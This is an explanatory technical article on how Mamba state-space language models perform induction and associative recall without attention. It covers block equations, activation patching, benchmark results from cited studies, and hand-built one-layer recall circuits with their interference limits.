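# How Mamba copies from context: induction and associative recall without attention

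## Copying from context and the parts of a Mamba block

Mamba is a neural-network architecture for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) proposed it as a rival to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and reads all of it at each prediction, using an operation called attention. Mamba replaces attention with a fixed-size grid of numbers in each layer, called the state, which it updates once per token. Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the state has to retain any information the model will need later.

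Copying from context is hard for this kind of memory. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, a good model should predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Gu and Dao use this example to explain what they want from a sequence model. Mamba can do this, but how it does so has been an open question. Most of what researchers know about circuits (small sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour) comes from transformers, and it is uncertain how much of that applies to a model without attention. The answer matters for current systems because developers have put layers of the second version, Mamba-2, into large hybrid models, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3*.

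### Induction and associative recall

Induction means completing a pattern from context. After seeing A followed by B, the model predicts B when A appears again, whatever A and B are. "Harry Potter" is an imperfect example, because a model may know the name from its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by testing on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised common word pairs can't help.

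Associative recall is a stripped-down laboratory version. The model reads a list of pairs and then one item from the list, as in

```
A 6 B 3 A
```

and should output 6. In this list A is the key, 6 is its value, and the second A is the query. The multi-query version, MQAR, asks for several values in one sequence. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe a layout with all the pairs first and the queries after them, for instance:

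```
A 6 B 3 C 7 B 9 C 0 2 A 5
```

The first six tokens list three key-value pairs. The correct outputs are 3 at the second B, 7 at the second C and 6 at the second A, and only these three positions are scored. The remaining tokens are random filler. Keys come from one half of the vocabulary and values from the other, and no key occurs twice in the list.

These rules make recall easier than induction in running text. A recall model can tell from a token's identity whether it is a key or a value, and it never has to recall what followed a value such as 6. In prose, any pair of neighbouring tokens may recur, "Potter said" as well as "Harry Potter", and nothing marks in advance which pair will matter. Success on MQAR therefore shows that a model can store and retrieve pairs, but not that it can do so when every token might be both a key and a value.

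### How a transformer does it

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. It takes a vector at the current position, compares it with a vector at each position so far, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and brings back the weighted sum of what those positions hold. (The literature calls the vectors queries, keys and values, borrowing the same retrieval metaphor. Here the bare words mean tokens.)

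Predicting "Potter" after the second "Harry" is hard for a single attention head. The head can easily match the second "Harry" to the first, but that position holds only "Harry", and the answer is one position later. Transformers solve this in two steps. First, a previous-token head in an early layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Potter" also records that the preceding token was "Harry". An induction head in a later layer then uses this record to match the current "Harry" to the position of "Potter", and copies "Potter" towards the output. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads as heads that attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability.

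The circuit takes two layers because the second step reads what the first has written. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on character sequences containing a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same character, which was drawn again for every new sequence. Two-layer models predicted these following characters with over 99% accuracy once they had appeared, or 95% when the triggers also varied. One-layer models reached about 55%.

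Olsson and colleagues say they have strong causal evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small attention-only transformers. They describe their evidence for large transformers as mostly correlational.

### Inside one Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks. Each block reads a vector of D numbers at every position and adds its own output to it before the next block reads the sum. Leaving out constant offsets and normalisation, the original block computes the following at position t:

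```
1  input projection    p_t = W_p u_t        z_t = W_z u_t
2  short convolution   q_t[d] = w_0[d] p_t[d]   + w_1[d] p_(t-1)[d]
                              + w_2[d] p_(t-2)[d] + w_3[d] p_(t-3)[d]
3  activation          x_t = SiLU(q_t)
4  selection           B_t = S_B x_t        C_t = S_C x_t
                       Δ_t = softplus(S_Δ x_t)
5  state update        h_t[d,n] = exp(Δ_t[d] A[d,n]) h_(t-1)[d,n]
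                                  + Δ_t[d] B_t[n] x_t[d]
6  read-out            y_t[d] = sum over n of C_t[n] h_t[d,n]
7  gate                g_t = y_t × SiLU(z_t), number by number
8  output projection   o_t = W_o g_t
```

Two learned matrices, W_p and W_z, each expand the input u_t from D numbers to 2D, giving a content branch p_t and a gate branch z_t. The 2D numbers in each branch are called channels, indexed by d.

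Line 2 is the short convolution. Within each channel, it takes a weighted sum of the current value and the three before it. The four weights, w_0 to w_3, are fixed after training and don't depend on the text. A channel with a large w_0 passes on the current token, while one with a large w_1 passes on the previous token. SiLU then multiplies the result by its own sigmoid (a curve running from 0 to 1), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero.

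In line 4, how the vector x_t is stored depends on x_t itself. The matrix S_B maps x_t to B_t, N numbers that determine where in the state the token goes, and S_C maps x_t to C_t, another N numbers that determine what to read out. The step size Δ_t has one entry per channel, and softplus, log(1 + e^a), keeps it positive.

The state h_t is a grid of 2D channels by N slots. Line 5 first shrinks the old contents and then adds the new token. A holds learned negative numbers, so exp(Δ_t A) always lies between 0 and 1. (Gu and Dao's paper states a slightly more elaborate formula for the write, known as zero-order hold. The released code uses the simpler product of step size and B, as Lahoti and colleagues point out.)

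The step size thus controls both writing and forgetting. In a slot where A is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the contents and adds the new token at a hundredth of its strength. A step size of 2 keeps about 14% and adds the new token at double strength. Gu and Dao call this selection, meaning that the input determines, token by token, whether the slot stores new content or preserves what it has. This can hurt recall, because a strong write in a channel also weakens the pairs already stored there. Having slots that decay at different rates reduces the problem somewhat. Gu and Dao initialize the entries of A to −1, −2 and so on down to −N, so at a step size of 0.1 the slowest of sixteen slots keeps 90% of its contents and the fastest keeps only 20%.

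Lines 6 to 8 retrieve the information. C_t weights the slots of each channel and sums them, the gate scales each channel up or down according to the current token, and W_o shrinks the result back to D numbers.

Skeptric's *Mamba Lanugage Model Inference*, a blog post, prints the layers of a small released model, which has 24 blocks, a width D of 768, and therefore 1,536 channels inside each block. With the usual sixteen slots per channel, one layer's state holds 24,576 numbers. An ordinary attention layer of the same width stores 1,536 numbers for every token it has processed, so the Mamba layer's entire state takes as much space as sixteen tokens do in the attention layer.

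### The attention map hidden in the recurrence

Line 5 is a rule for one step. Applying it repeatedly from an empty state shows what the layer computes over a whole text. After one token the state in channel d holds Δ_1 B_1 x_1. After two it holds the same thing shrunk once, plus Δ_2 B_2 x_2. Carrying on and then reading out with C_t gives

```
y_t[d] = sum over s ≤ t of  weight_(t,s)[d] × x_s[d]

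weight_(t,s)[d] = sum over n of
    C_t[n] × exp( A[d,n] (Δ_(s+1)[d] + ... + Δ_t[d]) ) × Δ_s[d] B_s[n]
```

The output at position t is a weighted sum of the inputs at position t and all earlier positions. The weight on the input x_s is the product of C_t, the accumulated decay from s to t, B_s, and the step size at s. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived this form in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* and interpreted it as attention, where C_t corresponds to the query, B_s to the key, and x_s to the value.

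The analogy is algebraically exact, but the resulting maps behave differently from a transformer's. No softmax forces the weights to be positive or sum to one, so a strong match does not lower the weights of other tokens, and unwanted tokens contribute to the output unless their B vectors are nearly perpendicular to C_t. The weights also depend on distance, through the decay. Each channel has its own map, and Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has roughly 100N times as many maps as a transformer layer, too many to inspect one by one.

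The weights are also easy to misread because s indexes positions, and each x_s already blends up to four tokens before it reaches the state. A high weight on the position of "Potter" may reflect "Harry", which the convolution has carried there. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025) extends the derivation to most of the block, including the convolution and gate, so the resulting maps come closer to showing each token's contribution.

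### Where can the key meet the value?

For the input A 6 B 3 A, the layer should return the 6 from position 2 when it reaches position 5. The weight on position 2 in the formula therefore has to be large, so C_5 has to match B_2. The layer can easily compute C_5 from the current token, A, so B_2 also has to contain information about A, even though the token at position 2 is 6.

In a first layer with no convolution, B_2 depends only on 6. Training could in principle tune the weights so that A's read vector matches 6's write vector, but this would be useless if the next sequence paired A with 9. C_5 does match B_1, because both are made from A, but that match retrieves x_1, which is A again. The layer stores each token under a write vector made from that same token. Induction needs the value stored under a write vector made from the key, so the two tokens have to be combined at one position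 before the write.

In a Mamba block, the short convolution and the state carry information from one position to another. Every other step works on one position at a time.

The convolution could join the two tokens within a single layer, because at position 2 its window covers both A and 6. If some channels carry the previous token and others the current one, S_B can select the previous token and S_C the current one, and the state then stores 6 under A. The convolution's weights are fixed by distance, but that is enough here, since a previous-token head in a transformer also supplies only the token one position back. Koren and colleagues give explicit weights that work this way.

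The state could also carry A to the next position, but this would require a second layer. An earlier block would hold A briefly and output it there, as a previous-token head does, and a later block would store A together with the token that follows it. This would more closely match the transformer circuit.

The window reaches three tokens back, so it still covers both A and 6 at position 3, when B arrives. The equations therefore allow a model to write the pair either at the value itself or one token later. Finding out which of these options trained models use requires experiments, beginning with interventions on small models.

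Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels. Each head has a single decay value per token, so everything stored in it fades at the same rate, whereas the original Mamba has a separate value for every channel and slot. In Mamba-2, the weight on an earlier position is therefore the product of the match between C_t and B_s, the step size, and one forgetting factor.

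The other change is that Mamba-2 computes B and C directly from the block's input, in parallel with the content, instead of from the convolved x_t. Accounts differ on whether the convolution is then applied to B and C too. One set of equations in Dao and Gu's paper applies it only to the content. Lahoti and colleagues describe it as acting on the content and often on B and C, and code such as *core mamba*, on Hugging Face, runs it over all three.

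The discrepancy affects what one layer can do. If the convolution touched only the content, B_2 would again depend on 6 alone, while x_2 would hold both A and 6. The first layer alone could then retrieve the token before 6, but not the token after A. With B convolved as well, B_2 can carry A while x_2 carries 6. The three convolutions use separate weights, so a researcher can disturb the one that feeds B without changing the other two.

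### Patching

The equations only show what a block could do. To find out what a trained model does, researchers intervene while it runs. The standard technique is activation patching, which replaces one internal activation (a number or vector the model computes) with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which suits the recall task well.

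We first run the model on A 9 B 3 A and save its activations. We then run it on A 6 B 3 A, where it should answer 6, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of the first block at position 2, with the saved version. If the answer moves from 6 towards 9, that activation carries the value. If the answer doesn't change, the value travels by another route or has already moved to a later position. Repeating this for every layer and position traces the value's path from position 2, where the two inputs differ, to position 5, where the model outputs its answer.

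The second input determines what the test can find. Changing 6 to 9 traces the value but not the key. To trace the key, one would use C 6 B 3 A. This control over what is traced is the main advantage over ablation, a cruder method that sets an activation to zero or to its average and so destroys everything the activation held.

The direction of copying also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda think people underrate this. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether they are necessary. In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting any one part breaks the answer, so the necessity test finds them all.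 The sufficiency test finds only the neuron, because restoring "Nobel" without "Peace" doesn't bring back the answer.

Joining a key to a value is the same kind of combination. The opposite problem would arise in a model where the convolution and an earlier layer's state could each join them alone. Corrupting only one would leave the answer intact, and a careless reader would conclude that neither mattered.

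Ordinary patching also lets a change spread to everything downstream, while path patching confines it to chosen routes. This matters in the original Mamba block because x_2 is the content of the write and also determines B_2, C_2 and Δ_2. Suppose the saved run is C 6 B 3 A. Replacing x_2 with its saved value everywhere would alter all four. Path patching can recompute only B_2 from the saved x_2 and leave the other three unchanged. If the model then fails to answer 6, the key was reaching the state through B.

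Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test whole explanations. The researcher names the routes that supposedly matter, feeds every other route a different input, and measures how far the model's predictions shift. They tested the textbook induction circuit in a real two-layer attention-only transformer. A score of 0% is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means reproducing the model's error on every example. The minimal circuit scored 28.2%. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, which pass along information about the same few tokens, raised the score to 48.6%. The two-step account is therefore only part of what happens even in the kind of model it was made for, so a Mamba circuit that explains only some of the behaviour would not be unusual.

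## Behavioural tests: what Mamba can copy and where it slips

### One pair across a million tokens

The paper that introduced Mamba in 2023 gave the first evidence that it could do induction. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba to recall the token that had followed a key earlier in a random sequence. The training sequences were 256 tokens long and used a vocabulary of only 16. The model made no errors at any length they tested, from 64 to 1,048,576 tokens.

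The test compared Mamba with two older attention-free designs, Hyena and H3, and with attention models using three kinds of position encoding. H3 is built on S4, a predecessor of Mamba's state layer, and S4's settings don't depend on the input. All the other models solved the task at 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell to 67.6% for the best attention model, 44.1% for Hyena and 39.5% for H3. At 16,384 tokens, the longest input the attention models could fit in memory, every model except Mamba was close to the one-in-sixteen accuracy expected from guessing.

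The test requires the model to store very little information over a long sequence. One token out of 16 is four bits, and at the usual settings each layer of this model has a state of 2,048 numbers. The long gap tests whether the layer can keep a stored token intact. In a slot where A is −1, keeping 90% of a write for a million tokens requires an average step size of about one ten-millionth. The model may have learned tiny step sizes for filler, or values of A close to zero, and its perfect score is consistent with either.

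It provides little evidence of how well Mamba copies long text. If a passage of random tokens occurs twice, the model must store the whole first copy to predict the second. Longer passages contain more information, but the state stays the same size.

### Copying strings and looking up phone numbers

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to read a string of random letters and write it out again. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole string matched. Mamba could learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, but it needed about a hundred times as many training examples as the transformers. For strings of up to 30 letters, it needed ten times as many.

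In another experiment, the training strings had at most 50 letters. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero just past that length, while a transformer with a position scheme designed for copying stayed close to perfect up to 1,000 letters. The contrast is large, even though scoring whole strings exaggerates such drops, since a model that gets 99% of letters right will reproduce only about 5% of 300-letter strings without error.

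The failure just past 50 letters must come from what the model learned from short strings, not from a full state. A hundred random letters carry about 470 bits, which would fit in fifteen 32-bit numbers, and the states of this 24-layer model together hold more than 1.5 million numbers. The architecture can also copy 300 letters if its training includes strings that long. Perhaps the model's step sizes let the state's contents fade too soon. Or the model may not have relied on the state. Each short convolution reaches three tokens back, so a chain of 24 reaches 72, which covers the distance between a letter and its copy in every training example.

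Jelassi and colleagues narrowed down the cause with two lookup tasks. In one, the model reads a string, then a few tokens taken from it, and has to output what followed those tokens in the string. In the other, the tokens to look for come before the string. Mamba did poorly on the first task beyond its training length of 30, but generalised perfectly on the second. Both tasks require it to match a key and return what comes next, but only the second lets it ignore everything that doesn't match. Mamba's difficulty is therefore in keeping many candidates available at once, though the result doesn't show whether they are lost during writing, storage or reading.

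The same gap appeared between pretrained Mamba models and Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, at sizes from roughly 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text. But when the prompt contained two copies of a passage and the first word of a third, the smallest Pythia completed the copy far more reliably than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words hurt both families but Mamba more, and the largest Mamba then copied no 300-token string correctly. This is consistent with a limited memory that benefits from compressible text, and also with a model that partly reconstructs the passage from its knowledge of English. The two explanations are hard to distinguish from behaviour alone.

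Jelassi and colleagues also gave the models a phone book with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) reports the same problem in larger models. Mamba and Mamba-2 models with 8 billion parameters began to make phone-book errors beyond about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, in the right places, which the paper calls fuzzy memory. The model can therefore keep part of an entry rather than only keeping or losing all of it. Interference, where many pairs overlap in one state and blur each other, would produce such errors, but so would gradual fading.

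Even when the prompt began by naming the wanted person, the 8-billion-parameter Mamba models did worse than a transformer. This is surprising because small Mambas did the lookup task perfectly when given the key in advance. But the small models had been trained on exactly that task, so the architecture can probably filter by an earlier instruction, but ordinary language training doesn't teach it to do so reliably.

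### Counting pairs in pretrained models

A phone book gets longer as it gains entries, so errors in these tests could come from more pairs or more distance. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, separated the two by padding every prompt to 1,200 tokens. Falcon-Mamba-Inst-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered slightly more than 80% of queries correctly when the prompt held few pairs, but its accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose towards 160.

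They then split each prompt into chunks, ran the model on each chunk separately with the query attached, and kept the most confident answer. Accuracy no longer depended on the number of pairs. The model could evidently match keys to values when few pairs shared a state. Length alone can't account for the original decline, but crowding could reduce accuracy in more than one way. Each new pair may interfere with the others when the model reads the state, or writing it may shrink what is already there.

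Koren and colleagues ran a simplified version of this test on four pretrained Mamba-2 models, from 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A prompt lists pairs of random eight-letter keys and five-digit values, then repeats one key:

```
qcfhfxbi=12277, gmcamfhj=91471, vgpdjtrp=14082, gmcamfhj=
```

The correct continuation here is 91471. The models had no training on the task. For each number of pairs, the researchers made 30 random lists and ran 32 queries on each. Accuracy fell with the number of pairs at every model size. The largest model did best, but the three smaller ones didn't rank in order of size, as they should have if only state size mattered.

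Training also matters. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) compares two Mamba-2 models of similar size on phone books, an 8-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia and the 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral-Mamba, which Mistral AI tuned to follow instructions for writing code. Codestral-Mamba was consistently more accurate, which the researchers presume is due to the instruction tuning. To make its errors show, they gave it 400 entries instead of 150.

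Results on Koren and colleagues' prompts are harder to explain than results on MQAR because of the prompts' format. An equals sign comes just before every value, so a layer that joined each token only to the one before it would store every value under "=". Tokenizers also tend to split random letters into several pieces. To succeed, a model has to use more of the convolution's window or assemble the key over several layers, and the scores are consistent with either method.

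### Changing where the pairs are

Standard MQAR always puts the key-value pairs first. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trained 130-million-parameter Mamba models with the pairs at the start of the sequence, near the end, or scattered through it, and tested each model on all three layouts.

| Pairs in the test | Trained with pairs at start | Trained with pairs near end | Trained with pairs scattered |
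|---|---|---|---|
| At start | 99.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| Near end | 15.4% | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| Scattered | 22.4% | 54.1% | 81.0% |

A Mamba model trained with the pairs at the start of the sequence had near-perfect recall in that layout but lost most of it when the pairs moved. A Pythia model of the same size, trained the same way, still scored about 94% on the other two layouts. You et al. then repeated one key with a different value in each quarter of the sequence. Mamba models trained on early pairs mostly returned the value from the first quarter, while those trained on late pairs mostly returned the value from the last quarter.

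They call this a positional shortcut. It may be a sensible solution to the training task, where everything after the list is random filler. Storing filler would only damage the stored pairs, so it makes sense to stop writing when the list ends. A model that does this will miss any pairs that come later. Alternatively, the model might write the late pairs but fail to read them. You et al. plotted the attention-like weights of one layer and found them concentrated on the start of the sequence wherever the pairs were. Each weight is the product of the write, the decay and the match with C, so the plot can't distinguish between these two explanations.

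Their explanation is that the step size depends on the short convolution, which covers only a few neighbouring tokens. This limit holds strictly only in the first layer, because later layers receive inputs that earlier states have already shaped. To test the explanation, they added a long convolution that adjusts the step size using distant tokens. For models trained on early pairs and tested on late ones, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 42.0%. Doubling the number of slots in the state instead gave 40.2%, so this comparison only weakly supports their explanation.

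Larger states had a clearer effect when the pairs were scattered in both training and testing. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 88.6% with twice as many slots and to 96.9% with four times as many. The original state seems to have been too small, perhaps because a model that can't tell where the pairs will be has to store filler too. Quadrupling the slots brought no further improvement when the model was trained on early pairs and tested on late ones (35.9%), which suggests that this failure has a different cause.

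You et al. also say that Hyena and RWKV, another attention-free model, don't have the positional shortcut. But both scored below 5% on scattered pairs even when trained on them, and below 5% after the layout changed. Accuracy that low leaves little room for a drop, so the absence of one doesn't show that the models lack the shortcut.

Mamba also had trouble with longer keys and values. After training on single-token keys and values, it scored 0% on two-token values. You et al. attribute this to reliance on a simple template. A more specific possibility is that, because no value ever acts as a key in the training task, training does not reward the model for storing the token that follows a value. The second token of a two-token value is in that position.

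In a harder variant, all the two-token keys ended in the same token. Accuracy stayed above 90% with four pairs, then fell sharply as more were added. A model that used only the last token would have had to guess among the four values, so Mamba was also using the first token. Keys that share a token probably get similar write vectors, which makes their stored values interfere. A convolution that gives the last token too much weight would also produce this decline.

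### Matching a sequence to its reverse

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles’ Heel of Mamba*, found a task on which small Mambas could fit the training data without learning the task. Each example contains five of the six possible orderings of three numbers, followed by a query, which is one of those five reversed. If the list includes 28 92 37 and the query is 37 92 28, the model has to give the position of 28 92 37 in the list. The filler between the list and the query is too long for the convolutions alone to bridge.

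Mamba reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but performed at chance on new sets of numbers. Two-layer transformers solved the task easily. Varying the scale of Mamba's initial weights and its depth, from two to five layers, almost never helped.

Chen and colleagues propose that this happens because the convolution weights each position differently. It blends the three tokens before they reach the state, and the blend of 28 92 37 has little in common with the blend of 37 92 28. Induction depends on the same unequal weighting. To store 6 under A, a layer must distinguish "A, then 6" from "6, then A", which a convolution with equal weights couldn't do.

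They supported this by letting the original tokens bypass the convolution on the way to the state, which allowed a two-layer Mamba to solve the task. But they also gave the modified model explicit position information, which they say played a significant role, so the convolution may not be the only cause of the original failure.

A second task supports the same conclusion. Each input has a number followed by two instruction tokens. Each token means adding or subtracting a fixed amount, except in the pair "3 4", which has a special result. The pair "4 3" never appears in training, so the model could apply its two operations in turn or treat it like "3 4". When its initial weights were small, Mamba favoured applying the operations in turn in almost every setting. When they were larger, it learned neither solution. With small initial weights but every convolution weight set to one, it tended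 to treat "4 3" like "3 4".

These sequences are only eight tokens long. When the researchers cut every path through the state from the number and the instructions to later tokens, the answers hardly changed, because the convolutions had carried nearly all the information. A correct answer at short range therefore doesn't prove that the model used its state.

### What the answers leave open

Gu and Dao's model must use its state to copy at long range, since its two convolutions together reach back only six tokens. But we can't tell from its perfect score which layer did the copying. Gu and Dao used two layers because attention needs two for induction, though one Mamba layer might have been enough.

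Accuracy also can't show whether a pair enters the state at the value or one token later (a delayed write). Given the list A 6 B 3 and the query A, both kinds of model answer 6. Querying immediately after the value, as in A 6 A, doesn't reveal the difference either. A Mamba block updates its state before reading from it, so even a pair that enters the state at the second A is available for the answer.

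## Circuits built on paper: weights that let one layer recall

One layer is enough for associative recall. Koren and colleagues prove this by writing down weights with which a single layer always recalls correctly.

They first simplify the block by removing the gate, activation function and normalisation, keeping the step size constant, and preventing the state from decaying. That leaves a projection, a convolution, a running sum and a read-out, all linear.

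### The weights

Each token enters as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a single 1 in that token's own place. The width D and the number of slots N both equal V, and the convolution covers only two positions. The weights are then as follows:

```
W_p    copies the token twice, filling 2V channels
conv   first V channels:  w_0 = 0, w_1 = 1   (previous token)
       last V channels:   w_0 = 1, w_1 = 0   (current token)
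S_B    reads the first V channels, so B_t = previous token
S_C    reads the last V channels,  so C_t = current token
W_o    keeps the last V channels and drops the others
```

After the convolution, x_t holds the previous token and the current one side by side. The state update multiplies x_t by B_t, so the half that W_o keeps gains the current token, stored under the previous one. Reading with C_t then gives

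```
y_t = sum over s ≤ t of  token_s × (token_(s-1) · token_t)
```

The dot product in brackets is 1 if the token before position s is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore whatever followed the current token earlier in the sequence. For A 6 B 3 A, the steps are:

| Position | Token | What the layer stores | Match with the query A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing, as no token precedes it | 0 |
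| 2 | 6 | 6 under A | 1 |
| 3 | B | B under 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 under B | 0 |
| 5 | A | A under 3 | 0 |

The only term in the sum is a single 6, so the layer outputs 6. The state already contains the fifth row when the layer reads from it, but that row is stored under 3, so a query for A doesn't retrieve it.

Two of the four stored pairs, B under 6 and A under 3, are useless for associative recall, but they make the circuit capable of induction. If the last token had been 6, the output would have been B.

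The simplifications are fairly minor. SiLU maps 0 to 0 and 1 to about 0.73, so restoring the activation would only rescale these one-hot vectors. An ordinary Mamba block already has the 2D channels that the two copies need.

### Shorter codes and the errors they cause

The main obstacle is the size of this layer's state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would hold 5 billion numbers, compared with 24,576 in a layer of the small released model described earlier. A practical layer has to represent tokens by much shorter lists of numbers, called codes.

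A space of D dimensions has room for only D exactly perpendicular directions, but far more if they may overlap slightly. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, in the form Koren and colleagues use, the overlaps among V codes (the dot products between different codes) can all stay within ε of zero if each code has about 4 log V / ε² numbers, where log is the natural logarithm. For 50,000 tokens and overlaps of at most 0.1, each code needs about 4,300 numbers, compared with 50,000 if the codes were exactly perpendicular. Doubling the vocabulary would add fewer than 300 more.

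Koren and colleagues compress each token twice. The embedding first gives it a code of D numbers, which the state stores as the value. A second matrix then shrinks this code to N numbers to form the key B and the query C. Because B and C use the same matrix, a query still matches its own key.

The price is that a query also matches other keys a little. Suppose each code has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.1 with every other code. In the worked example, querying A now retrieves a mixture of codes:

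```
1 × 6  +  0.1 × B  +  0.1 × 3  +  0.1 × A
```

The layer scores each token by comparing its code with this mixture. The correct answer, 6, scores 1 plus three small terms of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.03. The wrong value, 3, scores 0.22: 0.1 because its code resembles that of 6, another 0.1 because the layer stored 3 under B, whose code resembles that of A, and 0.02 from the other two entries. The answer is still 6, but the mixture contains some of the wrong value.

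More pairs bring more leaks, and since overlaps can be negative as well as positive, a leak can lower the right score or raise a wrong one. Koren and colleagues work out when the right answer is safe even if every leak goes the wrong way. For a single query after F pairs, with overlaps of up to ε_v between value codes and ε_k between key codes, the condition is

```
ε_v + ε_k + 2F ε_v ε_k < 1/2
```

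With both overlaps at 0.1, this guarantees perfect recall for up to 14 pairs.

The guarantee is very conservative. Forty leaks of 0.01 add up to 0.4 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.06 if their signs are random. For a vocabulary of 1,024, the condition requires a width and a state size of about 650 each to store even one pair, but Koren and colleagues trained a one-layer Mamba to perfect recall over that vocabulary with a width of 64 and 32 slots. Their formula for the probability of recall therefore treats the leaks as random noise.

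A designer can also eliminate some of the interference. No MQAR token is both a key and a value, so the codes for keys and values can occupy perpendicular subspaces. A query for A then has no overlap with the useless pairs stored under 6 or 3. This doesn't work for running text, where the same token can be both a key and a value.

### Why one layer struggles without the convolution

Without the convolution, what a first layer writes depends only on the current token, so a given token always adds the same block of numbers to the state, wherever it appears. Let g(A) stand for what A adds. If nothing fades, then

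```
state after A 6 B 3  =  g(A) + g(6) + g(B) + g(3)
state after A 3 B 6  =  g(A) + g(3) + g(B) + g(6)
```

These are the same state. A query for A adds g(A) to both and reads both with the same C, so the layer gives the same output, although the right answers are 6 and 3. The state records which tokens have appeared but not how they were paired. The layer can at best guess among the values it has seen, so with F pairs it is right one time in F. When Koren and colleagues trained a simplified layer this way on lists of 16 pairs, it scored 6%, or about one in 16.

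Fading does make the two states differ, because recent tokens weigh more than older ones. But order then enters only through these weights, and that isn't enough if the layer uses the same step size for every token. Consider four lists, each followed by the query A:

```
A 6 B 3   should give 6
B 3 A 6   should give 6
A 3 B 6   should give 3
B 6 A 3   should give 3
```

The output is a sum of contributions that each depend only on a token and its position. For the layer to answer all four lists correctly, the score for 6 minus the score for 3 must add up to a positive number over the first two lists and a negative number over the last two. But both pairs of lists contain the same tokens in the same positions. In each pair, A and B each appear once in position 1 and once in position 3, and 6 and 3 each appear once in position 2 and once in position 4. The two totals are therefore equal, so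 the layer must get at least one list wrong.

This proof doesn't apply to selective update, because the step size at A also changes how much of the earlier contents the layer keeps. A layer could use this to favour tokens that came after A over tokens that came before it. It would still have to pick out the token directly after A, and do the same for every other key.

This seems to be hard in practice too. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) tested Mamba on sequences from random Markov chains, where a good prediction depends on what has followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Without convolution, a one-layer Mamba couldn't learn the best predictor, however wide it was, but a two-layer Mamba could. One-layer transformers also succeeded once they had convolutions on their query, key and value vectors, so the benefit of convolution isn't specific to Mamba.

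A second layer helps because the first can then replace the convolution. Suppose the first layer uses the same B, C and step size for every token, and its state keeps a tenth of its contents at each step, as it does when A is −1 and the step size is 2.3. Its output at each position contains the current token at full strength, the previous one at 0.1, the one before that at 0.01, and so on. The second layer also receives the current token directly, so it can subtract that token and multiply the rest by ten, which leaves mostly the previous token.

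The second layer then uses that remainder as B and stores the current token under it. For A 6 B 3 A, and with one-hot vectors again, the query A returns

```
1 × 6  +  0.1 × B  +  0.01 × 3  +  0.001 × A
```

which is clearly 6. This is the transformer's two-step circuit, with a fast-fading state in place of the previous-token head.

Training can also produce a two-step circuit, though it may differ from this one. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) trained Mamba without convolution on ATR, a variant of recall in which the distance between key and value can be longer and more variable. At a width of 256, the model reached 93.4%. After the researchers corrupted the input, restoring activations at the value's position recovered most of the performance, as we would expect if an earlier layer had already joined the key to the value there.

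### Exact solutions for three kinds of layer

Koren and colleagues' circuit uses a linear layer. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) earlier gave MQAR solutions that keep an activation function, but use the simpler ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, instead of SiLU. The solutions cover the original Mamba, Mamba-2, and a Mamba block whose state layer is S4D, a simplified version of S4. S4D's update does not depend on the input, so it writes, keeps and reads in the same way for every token.

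The required sizes grow as follows, up to constant factors. In this version of the task, F is both the number of pairs and the number of possible keys, and V counts only the possible values.

| State layer | Width D | Slots N | What joins key and value | What selects the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | F + log V | F | the shared convolution | C |
| Mamba-2 | log F + log V | log F | B's own convolution | C |
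| S4D | F log V | 1 | the shared convolution | the gate |

The Mamba solution uses one convolution output as content, B and C, instead of copying the token into two sets of channels, so the activation must select which parts to keep. Keys enter as one-hot vectors whose nonzero entry is 2, and values as one-hot vectors whose nonzero entry is 1. The convolution adds the previous token to twice the current one and subtracts 1 from every channel, then ReLU sets negative results to zero.

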